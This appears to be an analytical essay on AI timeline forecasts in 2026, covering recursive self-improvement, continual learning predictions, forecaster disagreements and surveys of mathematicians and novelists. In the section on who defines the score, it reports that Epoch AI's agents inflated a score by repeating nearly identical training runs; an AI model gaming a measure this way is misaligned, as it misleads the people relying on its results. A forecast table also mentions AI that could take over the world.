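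On 13 November, Patel wrote that he expected superintelligence by 2030, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He now thought AI might match the best people at AI research within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. He had also come to accept that automated researchers would solve the learning problem, an idea he had dismissed eleven months earlier.

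### Why AI research might come first

Patel still thought that models learn poorly, but he had changed his view of how much a poor learner can do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". (Recursive self-improvement is AI speeding up the development of better AI.)

His argument starts from the mathematics results, which came from models that nobody thinks learn as people do. He thinks AI research suits such models even better, since a researcher can measure whether a new training method produces a better model. He gives the transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017, as an example of how much an advance can rest on existing ideas. Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen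 that attention, its central mechanism, could carry information across long sequences.

Once AI does this work, Patel expects it to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so he is predicting roughly a sixfold speed-up, three times what METR estimated for Anthropic in its November report. The gains would also be general, since GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3. The automated researchers would improve learning too, so nobody would have to solve it beforehand.

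That last step is the weakest. Six years of progress made models far more capable but did not produce the video editor, so another six years' worth might not either, however quickly it came. In Qin and colleagues' memory tests, newer models started from a higher level but gained no more from experience than older ones. Automated researchers would probably have to work on learning directly, and they would need a way to measure it.

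### Who defines the score

Cindy Wu made this objection on X, and Patel discusses it at length. Wu argues that before anyone can raise a score, someone has to define it so that a model cannot cheat. In her view, turning vague concepts into such scores is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He also suggests measures that don't depend on how the model works, such as timing how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, counting the open mathematical problems it solves, or testing whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

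He adds that a method found using a narrow measure often works on many other tasks. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve translation, but the transformer also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Developers first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple programs, then found them useful in many other fields.

Wu's objection also applies to data, because someone has to decide which examples a model learns from. Patel paid for a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of how training data and model designs changed between 2019 and 2026. Han found that changes in data explained more of the progress than changes in design. Public data sets improved mostly through better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, work that machine learning researchers do without expertise in any other subject.

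Patel's reply is convincing for text prediction but less so for research judgement, where the experts in *TASTE* barely agreed with one another before they discussed the proposals. Wu's worry about cheating has direct support, because Epoch AI's agents inflated even a clear score by repeating nearly identical training runs. The relativity test would also be hard to run, because very little text survives from before 1700.

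*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion between three AI researchers that Patel published in September, raised a deeper version of the problem. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Charlie O'Neill of Baseten distinguished research with a clear goal from open-ended science, whose goal nobody can specify in advance. DeepMind had hoped to reach intelligence through games. Alec Radford at OpenAI instead tried predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, a choice O'Neill considers a flash of human intuition that no existing score would have suggested.

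The example supports the view that people will still be needed, but it also shows that such choices might require few of them. One person's decision about what to predict gave thousands of others years of measurable work. If AI took over that work, the field would still need people like Radford, but perhaps only a few.

### Predictions that have come due

According to Transformer, Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way." As of early December, the prediction looks wrong under most definitions of "solved."

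| What counts as a solution | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An assistant carries useful notes from one session to the next | Met before 2026 |
| A product updates its weights from everyday use | Met by Cursor, for programming |
| An agent makes lasting gains on new tasks and keeps its old abilities | Met in a few small tests, not reliably |
| A model gathers its own training data from any new experience and works out what problem it is solving | Not met |
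| After six months, an AI employee knows a job as well as a person would | Not met |

The fourth standard is close to that of Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning and gave an interview to Transformer. The last standard is Patel's.

张 reports that the three researchers in the September discussion would call continual learning solved once companies released a new model every hour. They expected the interval to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour. Cursor's five-hour cycle comes close. But O'Neill said that when developers keep making small updates for one company or one task, the usual methods cause catastrophic forgetting after a few hundred rounds. Reinforcement learning disturbs old abilities less, but it also adds little new knowledge.

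Douglas also forecast that robotics would start working much sooner than people expected. In late November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was still predicting that AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. That suggests robots could not yet do so.

Patel's own, more modest prediction for 2026 was that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning and that it would count as real progress. He was about half right. Cursor's updates fit his prediction of real progress, but the biggest companies still mostly sell assistants that save notes. The *AI 2027* commenter described developers retraining a model every week, and later every day, partly on data from its work, with a clumsy version in place by early 2027. Cursor was doing this more often than that in March 2026, though only for one product.

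Another prediction can be checked at the end of December. Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken told Patel in 2025 that by then a user would be able to tell an AI to do their taxes and leave it to collect the receipts, chase the invoices and file the form. Patel put the chance of that by 2028 at 50%. The earlier date looks optimistic after Epoch AI's November trial, in which no model met the standard for an employee on any task, although taxes follow clearer rules than most of Epoch AI's work.

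The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has made the clearest numerical miss. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. When November came, they concluded that it was. A common way to score a forecast squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so this one scores at least

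$$(1 - 0.04)^2 \approx 0.92,$$

where 0 is perfect and a guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. It is one event, and the factor of 1.7 is itself uncertain, because it rests on METR's rough estimate.

In this small set of predictions, people underestimated how well AI would do measurable research work and overestimated how well it would learn on the job. If the pattern holds, the gap between the two abilities may continue to widen, and a forecast of one will be a poor guide to the other.

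### What the current forecasts predict

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who discuss AI timelines often mean different things. They may mean when a system will have certain abilities, when it will affect the physical world, or when people will no longer be able to change course. These differences alone can explain the gap between two forecasts.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say a Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when an AI company would rather keep the AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters expect this in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

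The definition compares a company that has only AI researchers with one that has only human researchers. A real company could have both, and people might still add something even after an all-AI company would outperform an all-human one. The event also concerns only AI research. Its effect on biologists, for example, depends on how quickly the automated researchers would produce a system that can do biology.

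To get their dates, Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (on a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). Fitting their main model to that figure gives a median of February 2027. Simpler methods give later dates. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that the company says Claude leads points to late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up points to mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because much of their data comes from one company.

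| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI researchers alone beat the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November | AI is more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel, November | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| John Schulman, September | AI passes top experts at all computer work, including projects lasting years | 3 to 4 years |
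| Toby Ord, July | AI could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, debated Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted. The figure from Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is taken from a summary of the September discussion that Lambert had GPT-6 Astra write, in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). The summary should be treated with care, because it gives O'Neill's estimate for a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity as five to ten years, while 张 writes that all three speakers found two years quite credible.

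These forecasts also change a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Ord gave his forecast on 2 July, before the autumn's proofs and METR's report, so he may have changed it since.

Erdil's median of 2040 sounds relaxed, but he also gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Suppose that such an explosion would bring full automation with it. His chance for each of the years 2027 and 2028 is then about 11%. If nothing happens by 2029, the yearly chance until 2040 falls to

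$$1 - \left(\frac{0.5}{0.8}\right)^{1/11} \approx 4\%.$$

Patel's 2025 forecast had the same shape, with the best chance before 2030 and lower odds afterwards. A single date in the middle would mislead the doctoral student. On Erdil's numbers, the change could come before she finishes her thesis, but it is somewhat more likely to come when she is well into her career or later.

### Where the forecasters part ways

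Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion. AI systems that do research would have to keep making their successors better researchers for many rounds, with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

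Cotra's rough formula implies that a hundredfold increase in researchers' work would speed up progress only tenfold if computing for experiments stayed the same. Lambert expects such limits to slow progress. He argues that each extra agent running in parallel adds less than the last, that costs rise exponentially, and that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. He believes experiments could soon run ten times faster, but he doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and intuitions.

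In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert adds that AI will be superhuman at the engineering behind large models within a few years, but that this will not make the models very different in kind. Good ideas would then matter more than good execution. If he is right, people with research taste would become more valuable for a time, as Jones's argument about bottlenecks implies.

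The forecasters also disagree about how much taste AI already has. In the version of the AI Futures Project's model that fits METR's estimate, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This estimate is based on the pace of progress, not on tests of taste. AI does worse in direct tests, and the best model in *TASTE* did only slightly better than chance. But those tests used unfamiliar AI safety proposals, and a model might be much better at judging the next training experiment.

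Ord's disagreement comes closest to the original question about continual learning. Interviewed by Wiblin (2026), he imagines a data centre producing an extraordinarily intelligent system. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but whom nobody would put in charge of Apple. The system would still lack the company's history, relationships and trust, and experience of a few business cycles. He guesses that reaching a senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

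Kokotajlo thinks such limits will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research speeds up, because the new systems will learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. He may be right about how much an AI learns from each event. But even if superintelligence arrived in 2030, the biologist's cultures would grow no faster, and a junior member of her laboratory would still need to see some of them fail. Ord's delay seems most plausible for work that depends on slow experiments like hers, and least plausible for mathematics, which involves little waiting.

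Politics could matter more than any of this. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown, but its forecasters argue for a pause. If they persuade governments, people will be needed for longer because of a political decision rather than a limit on what AI can do. Mowshowitz, who gives a little under 50% odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, makes the same allowance.

### What mathematicians and writers expect

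Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October.

If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 5 or 6 percentage points. The larger risk is that worried people were more willing to answer. The question also measures the direction of change but not its size, so someone whose estimate fell from 60% to 55% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave.

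Such a survey is good evidence of morale and of what people may do next, but not of whether mathematics still needs them. A student may expect to leave because she thinks AI will do the work better, because she expects universities to hire fewer people, or because explaining a machine's proofs doesn't appeal to her. The fear could also cause a shortage of people who can check and direct AI's mathematics, if many who would have learned to do so leave before anyone knows whether they are needed.

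In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues put a more direct question to 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet the difference in wording moved the date by 69 years. That gap is larger than any between the forecasters of November 2026.

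Novelists seem as worried as the mathematicians. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey led by Clementine Collett, 51% of 258 published novelists in Britain thought AI was likely to end up entirely replacing their work. Many also said it had already reduced their income. The reports of lost income are firmer evidence than the predictions, because writers know what they earned last year, while whether AI replaces them depends on what readers and publishers will accept.
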